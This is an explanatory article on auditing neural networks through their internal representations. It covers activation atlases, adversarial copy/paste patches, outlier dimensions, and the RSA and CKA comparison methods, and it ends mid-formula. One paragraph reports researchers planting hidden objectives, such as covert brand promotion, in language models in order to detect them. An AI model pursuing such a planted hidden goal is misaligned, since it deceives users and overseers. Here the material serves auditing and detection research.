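# Can a model's own representation space be trusted to find its failures?

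## What it means to search a representation space for failures

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers choose the general form of the calculations, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training data. A failure is an output that is wrong by a standard outside the model, such as a label or a human judgement. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model for failures, can tell little from the finished settings about where the network will go wrong, and so has to look elsewhere.

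The obvious way to find a model's failures is to run it on labelled examples and count the errors, but labels cost money, and a test set holds only the situations that somebody thought to collect. Many auditors therefore also record the numbers the network computes on the way to its output and use them as a map of the inputs. They hope that failures will lie close together on this map, near known failures, or far from everything else.

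### Activations, layers and distances

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. Each number is the activation of one unit, or neuron, for a given input. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), an announcement on Google's research blog, describes an image classifier with about ten layers of several hundred neurons each. One of its neurons might respond to a dog's ear, and another, in an earlier layer, to a high-contrast vertical line.

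*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, one per layer, so a three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) for an input x. The representation of x at layer two is the list of activations which that layer outputs, f₂(f₁(x)). Running N inputs through a layer of D neurons gives a table with N rows and D columns, where each row is the representation of one input.

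Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 512 numbers fixes a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's representation space. Nobody can picture this space, but the same arithmetic works there. A model has one such space for every layer, so an auditor who speaks of "the" representation space has already chosen a layer. The auditor faces a further choice with convolutional image networks, which apply the same neurons to hundreds of overlapping patches of a picture and so produce hundreds of lists per layer for a single image.

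The usual distance between two inputs is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in their lists. A common alternative is cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two points from the origin. It equals 1 when the directions coincide, even if one point is ten times as far out as the other. Neither measure is a reliable indicator of how alike the raw inputs are, since two photographs of elephants in different poses may have few pixel values in common and still lie close together in a late layer. The table of distances or similarities between all pairs of inputs is the similarity structure of the space. RSA and CKA, two standard methods for comparing networks, use this table as their input.

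There are two reasons to expect inputs that a model treats alike to lie close together. First, if the readout (the part of the network after the chosen layer) gets all its information from the representation, two inputs with exactly the same representation must get the same output. Inputs with nearly the same representation will usually get similar outputs, unless the readout magnifies the small difference. Second, a classifier trained to give one label to thousands of different dogs has to discard the differences among them somewhere before the output, and in practice it does much of this layer by layer.

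*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) provides some direct evidence of that gradual change. It took 1,000 test images from each of several datasets, found the nearest training image to each one at various layers, and compared that neighbour's label with the network's prediction. Agreement rose from the first layer to the last, reaching close to 100% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and close to 90% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Even in the best layer, roughly one CIFAR-10 image in ten had a nearest neighbour whose label differed from the prediction.

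Researchers had already used nearness to support or improve a model's outputs. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) compares a new input with the training inputs at each layer to check whether the training data support the prediction. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) applies the idea to language models. It stores a representation of each stretch of training text with the word that came next, retrieves the stored stretches nearest to a new text, and mixes their next words into the model's prediction. An audit instead uses neighbours to look for wrong outputs.

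### The search in four steps

An auditor first encodes a pool of inputs by running them through the model and keeping the activations at a chosen layer. The auditor then measures distances, either among the inputs or from each input to a reference, such as a known error or the training data, and picks candidates by some rule. The auditor might pick the inputs nearest to a known error or those farthest from the training data. Other options are to look for a slice, a group with a common property on which the model does worse than average, or a collision, two inputs that share nearly the same point although they call for different treatment. Finally, the auditor checks the candidates against an outside standard.

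The first three steps take little work because they need no right answers. But without right answers they cannot establish that the model has failed, since nobody can measure whether an output is wrong from the representation space alone. Each step can also miss failures. If the pool contains no photographs taken at night, for example, no choice of layer or distance will reveal that the model fails on them. A blind spot of a search is a kind of input on which the model fails and which that search does not find.

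The activation atlas is an early and well-known search of this kind. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) built one for InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs from the labelled ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. They ran one million training photographs through the network and kept the activations from one randomly chosen patch of each. They then used an algorithm called UMAP to lay these activations out as points on a flat surface, keeping many close neighbours close. They divided the layout into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a synthetic picture for each cell that would produce roughly the average activations. The finished map has regions of animal heads, fur, water, fruit, lettering and people.

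The new failure cases came from narrower maps that compared two classes. The researchers estimated how strongly each activation raised the score of either class and arranged the pictures by these estimates. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture resembled a baseball. They thought a single detector responded both to the red stitching on a ball and to the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. So they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". In a comparison of frying pans with woks, noodles appeared on the wok side, presumably because more of the woks in the training photographs contained noodles.

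Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, with patches of random noise as a control. The patches switched the label to the intended wrong class in about two images out of five, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a shorter account by two of the team, gives a success rate of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for some of the others. These are failures by any reasonable outside standard, since a whale with a baseball in the corner is still a whale. The photographs came from the training set, so the errors can't be explained by the whales being unfamiliar to the model.

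It is less clear how much the distances contributed to this success. They determined the layout of the map, but the suspicious pictures were identified by their estimated effect on the class scores, and a person had to think of a baseball. Carter and colleagues noted that they had tested only one model and that many pictures on the map suggested no working patch, and they expected a different approach to find such patches more systematically. The map also contains only activations that the sampled photographs produced, and reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts the relations between those activations.

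Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. For each pair of classes, they first generated ten synthetic patches that pushed images of one class towards the other. They encoded these patches and 265,457 natural images at the next-to-last layer, measured cosine similarity, and picked the 300 natural images most similar to any synthetic patch, leaving out those that already looked like the target class to the network. Then they pasted the 300 into 50 labelled photographs and kept the ten that worked best. The method found working patches for all nine earlier attacks of this type that they knew of, including those from the atlas. Across 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse, it produced 50,000 natural patches, of which 3,451 succeeded at least half the time.

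The search did much worse when the two classes had little in common. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake clothing for vehicles and other traffic objects. Only one natural patch in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. The natural patches were the nearest available to synthetic patches that worked. Perhaps nothing in the pool was near enough, or the similarity score captured the wrong aspects of the synthetic patches.

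### Three questions about the map

Those two explanations belong to different questions, and discussions of these methods often run them together with a third.

One question is whether the network gives the same output for inputs that are close together in its representation space. The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that it mostly does for inputs that are close in the last layer, and less so for those close in earlier layers. Even then, an input near a known failure may not be a failure, because the same output may be correct for it. For example, a photograph of a whale that the network labels "shark" probably lies among photographs of sharks, for which that label is correct.

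Distance may also fail to reflect what drives the output, because it adds up differences across all the activations, while the output may depend heavily on a few of them and hardly at all on the rest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) give an example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on 300 sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They then split the model's activations into 24,576 features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly zero values that people can try to label. One feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was on average about 56 times as strong on sentences where the model failed as on those where it succeeded. The feature responded to the 45 sentences in which John handed over "the keys", and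 the model failed on 42 of them.

The feature worked very well for finding failures, but it did not explain them. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it from the activations, accuracy on the 45 sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. In other random samples of sentences, the trouble with "the keys" persisted, but other features ranked first. This is a small study of one layer in one old model, and several features acting together, or an earlier layer, may still carry the cause. It does rule out the simplest explanation for the correlation, that this feature alone caused the failures.

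Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain recordings. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine a brain response that tracks the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red, the response may be tracking colour. Even a response that does track ripeness may play no part in the decision to eat the apple. They call a response functional if later processing uses it, and they consider direct intervention on the response especially strong evidence of such use. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) similarly distinguishes between what a classifier can read from a language model's activations and what influences or controls the output. A part of the representation is a causal feature if altering it changes the output.

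Some failures leave a trace in the representation space, but the remaining question is whether all of them do. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted hidden objectives in two language models, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand. They then looked for activity that a shared library of features built from four other models could not account for. The planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six runs, and an intervention reduced the planted behaviour to zero. However, Wu and Che knew there was something to find and had other models for comparison.

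A failure may not leave a trace in the representation space. Pohl and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that successive processing steps can preserve or reduce information about a feature but never increase it. If an early layer drops the difference between two inputs, no later layer can restore it, and the distance between them in those layers is zero. A failure can also arise after the chosen layer, when the readout misuses a good representation, and the inputs that cause it may look ordinary in the representation space. Both possibilities matter most for a self-referential audit, which relies only on the model's own representations.

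A small invented example helps to keep the three questions apart. It has four inputs that vary in colour and shape, and three models that each represent an input with two numbers, the first for colour and the second for shape.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| Red square | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | (3, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 0) |
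| Blue square | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, 0) |

Model A gives colour size 3 and shape size 1, and Model B reverses the sizes. Model C gives colour size 3 and drops shape, so its two red inputs share one point and its two blue inputs share another. The coordinates don't determine how the readout uses them. In Model A, for instance, the readout could classify inputs by shape using only the shape coordinate, even though it is smaller.

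## What sets the distances between inputs inside a model

Suppose Model A in the table above has to sort its inputs by shape, and its readout does this by checking whether the second number is positive. The red circle, at (3, 1), is closest to the red square, at (3, −1), which is 2 away and gets the opposite output. The blue circle, at (−3, 1), gets the same output as the red circle but is 6 away. Model B, with the same readout, gives the same four outputs, but there the red circle's nearest neighbour is the blue circle.

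Model A makes no mistakes about shape. Its distances mostly reflect colour because colour varies more.

### Why large variation dominates

For two inputs with activations x and y, the squared Euclidean distance is

d² = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …

with one term for each dimension. Averaged over randomly drawn pairs, each term equals twice the variance of that dimension, which is its average squared deviation from its mean. A dimension with 90% of the total variance therefore supplies 90% of the average squared distance. In Model A, colour has a variance of 9 and shape a variance of 1, which gives exactly that split. The readout appears nowhere in the formula.

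Cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin. It gives 0.8 for the red circle and the red square, and −0.8 for the red circle and the blue circle, so colour dominates here too. Cosine similarity is also sensitive to dimensions that are large but never change. If Model A had a third number that was always 100, the Euclidean distances would stay the same, but the two cosines would rise to 0.9998 and 0.998, and all four inputs would look nearly identical.

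*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) proposes that the importance of a direction in the space is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. In Model A, the output is not sensitive to colour, so colour has zero importance however much it varies.

### Which features training makes large

In a real network, the training procedure determines how much each feature varies. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several features equally well. In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary numbers and had to report two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network's accuracy on new examples confirmed that it had learned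 both perfectly.

The researchers then looked at the layer just before the output, where both features serve the same purpose of producing one yes-or-no answer. They predicted the activations from the value of each feature alone and measured how much of the total variance this explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%.

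Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but still favored the easy feature. The rest seems to come from the many ways of computing a complex feature. Different intermediate steps leave different patterns in the activations, and the final yes-or-no value predicts these patterns poorly. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

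However, an auditor can't assume that complex features take up little variance. Training with Adam, a common algorithm, and dropout, which randomly switches off units, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. Ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, both learned an object's colour more easily than its shape. The ordinary networks gave more variance to colour, but the ResNets gave more to shape. When each picture contained three objects and the labels were yes-or-no, the ResNets favoured colour and texture instead.

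The network made full use of the small features. Shifting the activations along the direction associated with each feature could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, so two inputs that differ only in that feature lie close together but get different answers, like the red circle and the red square. Reducing the space to its two directions of greatest variance, as people often do to draw a map, left the easy feature intact, but the hard one could then be identified no better than by chance.

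Variance does affect behaviour in some ways. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. Later training picks up a high-variance feature more easily, even if the original network used both features equally.

In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as a thought experiment about an extreme separation between representation and computation. Each step turns one encrypted representation into another, and decrypting the final one gives the same answer as the ordinary calculation. A system built this way could use a feature at every step while the pattern of its activations gave no usable sign of it. Lampinen and colleagues note that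 such encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason why trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

### A handful of dimensions in language models

In language models, a few dimensions can account for nearly all of the similarity between representations. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) by 768 numbers at each layer. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so the paper could calculate how much each dimension contributed to the similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, the average similarity was 0.98, and a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it.

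A large, constant dimension would raise all the similarities together and leave their order largely unchanged. To test whether this was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimension that contributed most and recalculated the similarities. The share of the variation in the original similarities that the new ones explained (r²) was only 0.028 in the last layer of XLNet and 0.046 in the second-to-last layer of BERT, so most of the pairs that had looked most alike no longer did. Across the later layers of the four models, between one and five dimensions largely determined the similarities. The earliest layers did not have this problem.

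The researchers also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated similarity had almost no effect on the predictions, while the mismatch was milder in BERT. Many of these "rogue dimensions" took unusual values at full stops or at the first token of a text, so a search for neighbours in a layer they dominate may mostly match tokens by punctuation and position.

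Those four models are old, but newer ones have similar outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same for every input. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the middle layers of ten models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that one direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

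The dominant direction also distorts sparse autoencoders. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained reproduced 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction.

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found a dimension that dominates similarity without affecting behaviour. They calculated how activations change when a sentence is negated, separately for English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. In two Gemma 3 models, the four directions of change had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96, which suggested that the languages represented negation almost identically. Setting one dimension to zero lowered the similarity to about 0.65. Adding or subtracting these directions could insert or remove a "not" in the models' translations, and leaving out that dimension changed success rates by half a percentage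 point or less on average. The Qwen and Llama models in the study had no comparable dimension.

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. To test the dominant directions more directly, Quemy shifted the activations by the same amount along different directions and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. Shifts along the eight directions with the most variance changed the probabilities about a fifth as much as shifts along eight random directions, and about a fiftieth as much as shifts along the eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. This is hard to reconcile with Salfati's measurements, in which GPT-2 was about equally sensitive in all directions, because importance would then simply follow variance.

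Variance still predicts which directions a model needs far better than chance does. When Quemy kept only the 32 highest-variance directions, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 29 to 269. Keeping 32 random directions instead raised it to about 29,000. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models he studied, where the variance is spread over many directions, the high-variance directions roughly coincided with those that affect the output.

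Other experiments seem to show that outliers matter a great deal. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight models. Setting them to zero noticeably reduced next-word accuracy in six of the models, in one case from 49.9% to 32.2%, but barely changed it in OPT and Gemma 2. Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions push the prediction towards common words such as "the".

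The two results are compatible if the models rely on an outlier's average value, not its variation. Setting a dimension to zero removes both. When Quemy removed only the variation along the two dominant directions and kept the mean, GPT-2 performed no worse. Macocco and colleagues likewise say the outliers they found act much like a constant term, which the other dimensions have to outweigh when a rarer word fits better. An auditor can't use a constant to see how two inputs differ, even if it is essential to the output.

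Outliers may be hard to design out of a model. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that they help regulate attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens in the text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outliers reappeared inside it. However, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained without the usual outliers by changing the training algorithm. An auditor therefore has to check each model for outliers.

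### The data change the map

Variance depends on both the model and the set of inputs. If the pool for Model A contained only red things, colour would not vary, and every distance would reflect shape. The choice of pool can also make a direction in the space seem to have a meaning it lacks.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggested a clear but different interpretation. On average, the researchers found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text.

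Random directions in the space produced patterns as often as neurons did, in about four out of five cases, while random groups of sentences did so in only 14% of cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the space, where each collection of sentences occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours with a common theme, which may have little to do with the direction itself. The people judging the lists also varied a good deal in how readily they saw patterns.

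The same illusion can mislead an audit. If the errors farthest along some direction all concern medical questions, that may only be because the pool had medical questions at that end. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such an analysis on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead uses one collection drawn from many sources, but notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

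### Repairs and what they assume

Several corrections can reduce the influence of dominant dimensions. Their effect on Model A, with its shape readout, shows how much they differ.

| Repair | Red circle to red square | Red circle to blue circle | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | Features matter in proportion to their variation |
| Centring | 2 | 6 | The average input is the right origin |
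| Standardising or whitening | 2 | 2 | All dimensions or directions matter equally |
| Removing the top direction | 2 | 0 | The direction with the most variance is irrelevant |
| Weighting by effect on the output | 2 | 0 | The readout uses the right features |

Centring subtracts the average activation from each input's activation. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosine similarities a great deal. Without centring, a cosine value means little by itself. For example, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between different prompts of around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and around 0.8 in Pythia. Centring can't correct for a dimension that varies enormously, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought little improvement in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

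If the outliers sit mainly at the first token, an auditor can leave that token out. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging over all tokens gave even random pairs of words a similarity of nearly 1.000, and correcting this required excluding the first token. This doesn't work in every model. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first token cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left that share at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

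Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions vary equally. It gave the most consistent improvement in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests. Removing the top few directions also helped in general, though the results depended heavily on how many they removed. However, they measured improvement by agreement with human ratings of how similar two words are, and a repair can increase that agreement without making distances better reflect what drives the model's output.

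Giving every dimension equal weight is also a strong assumption when most dimensions carry no useful information. Lampinen and colleagues point out that at most two dimensions can affect the output of their two-feature network, and the rest are noise. A measure that ignored variance would count that noise in full. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that, in large spaces, standardising removes the artificial similarity between points but makes the cosine values cluster around zero, where they are hard to tell apart.

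Whitening equalises the variance in every direction, including directions that combine several dimensions. The squared distance becomes (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y), where Σ is a table of how the dimensions vary together. The auditor has to estimate Σ from a sample. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), for example, uses 600 prompts per layer and adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable. Six hundred points can vary in at most 599 directions, so in a model with thousands of dimensions, as many current models have, that constant would determine the weight of the remaining directions. The number of directions kept also matters. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) used whitened representations to choose training examples and got the best results by keeping 768 of 4,096 dimensions.

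Another option is to choose a layer where no direction dominates. In Quemy's measurements, variance collapsed onto one or two directions in the last layers of GPT-2 and the middle layers of the Qwen models, but not in any layer of the small Pythia model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) similarly found that one or two directions account for most of the variance in the middle layers of some models, while in others it takes hundreds at every depth. When variance is spread evenly, distances reflect more of the representation as a whole, but a particular failure may still arise in a different layer.

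The most direct fix is to weight each difference by its effect on the output. Quemy does this with a matrix of weights, G, calculated from how small changes in the activations alter the predicted probabilities, so that the squared distance becomes (x − y)ᵀ G (x − y). Compressing activations to 32 numbers under this measure preserved predictions better than the best linear method in all six of his models. The measure is harder to apply in earlier layers, where the effect of a change depends on the input, and averaging over inputs was no better than variance at picking out the important directions. A more basic problem for an audit is that G reflects what the readout does, even when the readout is wrong. If a model wrongly ignores a feature, G gives that feature zero weight, and the inputs on which the model fails for that reason look identical to inputs it handles correctly.

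## How RSA and CKA compare similarity structures

An auditor can check one representation of the inputs against another, which might come from a different layer, a different model, the model's outputs, or people's judgments of how alike the inputs are. Comparing coordinates directly rarely works, because the fifth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in another, and one layer may have 512 neurons where the other has 4,096. RSA and CKA instead compare tables of the distances or similarities between inputs, which requires both representations to cover the same inputs.

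### Correlating two distance tables

The neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They wanted to relate brain recordings to computer models without first working out which unit of a model corresponds to which part of a recording.

*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes RSA in three steps. The researcher records a pattern of activity for each input, calculates a table of the distances between every pair of patterns, and correlates this table with a second one for the same inputs. The table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, so the researcher needs only the entries above the diagonal, called the upper triangle. For n inputs, the upper triangle contains n(n − 1)/2 distances, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs.

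The researcher has to choose a distance for comparing activity patterns and a correlation for comparing the two resulting tables of distances. A popular distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns, which disregards the overall level of activity. Euclidean distance is another option. For the tables, Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of distances follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Researchers often prefer Spearman when they have no reason to expect a straight line. To see whether a correlation could be due to chance, they shuffle the input labels of one table many times and count how often it matches the other table at least as well as it did before shuffling.

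Any measure that gives a distance for every pair of inputs can be used to build a table of distances. Kriegeskorte and Kievit mention similarity judgements, reaction times, and how often people mistake one input for another. Comparing two tables can also show where two systems differ, which a single correlation between them would not. In one study they describe, activity in a high-level area of the human visual cortex separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. People's similarity judgements showed the same divisions, but also separated human from nonhuman and man-made from natural.

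The four coloured shapes in the invented example form six pairs, with these Euclidean distances:

| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Red square, blue square | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Red circle, blue square | 6.32 | 6.32 | 6 |
| Red square, blue circle | 6.32 | 6.32 | 6 |

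The Pearson correlation is about −0.38 between A and B and about 0.998 between A and C. Yet A and B carry exactly the same information, while C has lost all information about shape, so a readout that uses C to sort the four inputs by shape gets two wrong.

Spearman correlation gives 0.50 for A and B and 0.87 for A and C. C is still the closer match to A, but the choice of correlation has changed the sign of the result for A and B, because ranks treat the small step from 6 to 6.32 like the large step from 2 to 6.

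The same method can compare a model's internal distances with its outputs. Suppose A and B both sort by shape, and the distance between two outputs is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The internal distances then correlate with the output distances at −0.44 in A and 0.998 in B. Neither model makes errors, so a poor match between internal and output distances is not by itself evidence of failure.

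### How linear CKA works

CKA uses similarities instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table with one row of activations per input, and Y the corresponding table for the second representation. The researcher centres both by subtracting each column's average, then calculates the dot product of every pair of rows, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. This gives two similarity tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between them when each is read as one long list:

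CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

In the example, the columns already average zero. With the inputs in the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square, the red circle's row of similarities is (10, 8, −8, −10) in Model A, (10, −8, 8, −10) in Model B and (9, 9, −9, −9) in Model C. The other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. Multiplying the first rows of A and B entry by entry and adding the products gives 100 − 64 − 64 + 100 = 72, so the four rows together give 288. The same calculation gives 1,312 for A with itself and for B with itself. The CKA of A and B is therefore 288/1312, or about 0.22. For A and C it is 1296/√(1312 × 1296), or about 0.99.

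An equivalent formula compares neurons instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. It makes the reason for these scores easier to see. Summed over the four inputs, the squared values of colour and shape are 36 and 4 in Model A, 4 and 36 in Model B, and 36 and 0 in Model C. The top of the fraction is 36 × 4 + 4 × 36 = 288 for A and B, and 36 × 36 + 4 × 0 = 1,296 for A and C. A feature counts in proportion to its variance in both models, so losing a low-variance feature barely lowers the score, however much the output depends on it.

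RSA and CKA are closely related. When RSA uses Euclidean distances, squaring them, centring the table by rows and columns, and multiplying by −½ gives exactly the centred similarity table that CKA uses.

### Which differences the scores ignore

Reordering a layer's neurons, rotating the whole space, or multiplying all the activations by the same positive number does not change the result of linear CKA or of RSA with Euclidean distances. But a rotation can change the result of RSA with the correlation distance, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) points out.

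RSA and CKA both respond to stretching one direction more than another, which is the only difference between Models A and B. If the auditor first standardises every dimension that varies, the CKA of A and B rises to 1 and that of A and C falls to 0.71, which looks like a better answer. An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), gives the same result after stretching or any other invertible linear transformation, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and skewing.

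Kornblith and colleagues objected to similarity measures that ignore stretching. They proved that any such measure gives the same score to every representation that has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. Some stretching of these representations can always put all the inputs at equal distances from one another, which leaves no structure to compare. They also argued that scale carries information, because the usual training methods are sensitive to it and networks that start from different random settings develop similar directions of large variance.

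One test of the measures used ten networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting points. For each layer of one network, each measure was used to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 1.4% or 10.6% for CCA, depending on how the CCA result was summarised. The gap was specific to these convolutional networks, and all the measures did reasonably well on Transformers, the design behind most language models. Matching layers is also an easy test for an auditor's purposes, because a measure can pass it by detecting only the few largest directions. In the layer before the output, two of these networks shared only about ten directions, one for each class.

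CKA did help find a fault in another of their experiments. They made a network eight times deeper, which lowered its accuracy, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, using the correct labels. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding nothing useful.

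### Why unrelated representations can score high

Two tables of random numbers should have a similarity near zero, but CKA can give them a high score when there are many dimensions and few inputs. The cause is the diagonal of the similarity table, where each input is paired with itself.

Suppose both representations consist of d independent random numbers for each of n inputs, with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's similarity to itself is then about d, while its similarity to another input is typically about √d in size and may be positive or negative. In the numerator of the CKA formula, the n products of diagonal entries add up to about nd², and the other products mostly cancel. In the denominator, the entries are squared, so they can't cancel, and the total is about nd² + n²d. CKA is therefore about d/(d + n).

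Murphy and colleagues cite a more exact approximation, which is d/(d + n + 1) for two representations of equal width d compared on n inputs. Two unrelated layers with 4,096 neurons each would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.04 on 100,000. An auditor who compared a narrow and a wide layer with the same reference could easily find the wide one more similar just because it is wider.

One test compared brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects with the layers of two image networks. Shuffling the recordings, so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture, hardly changed the ordinary CKA score.

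The debiased version removes the diagonal. It sets each input's similarity to itself to zero and then centres the remaining entries with a slightly different formula:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (row total + column total)/(n − 2) + grand total/((n − 1)(n − 2))

The diagonal stays at zero, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The result can range from −1 to 1. With this version, shuffled and random data scored about zero. Correctly paired data from brain scans (fMRI) scored slightly above zero and reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later ones. Data from MEG, a second kind of brain recording, showed no similarity to the networks, although ordinary CKA had suggested substantial similarity.

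RSA's correlation already leaves out the diagonals of the similarity matrices, and its average over all possible shuffles of the inputs is zero. With few inputs, a single shuffle can still score high.

Debiased CKA can err in the other direction when someone records only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then comes out too low on average, by a factor of about

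1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

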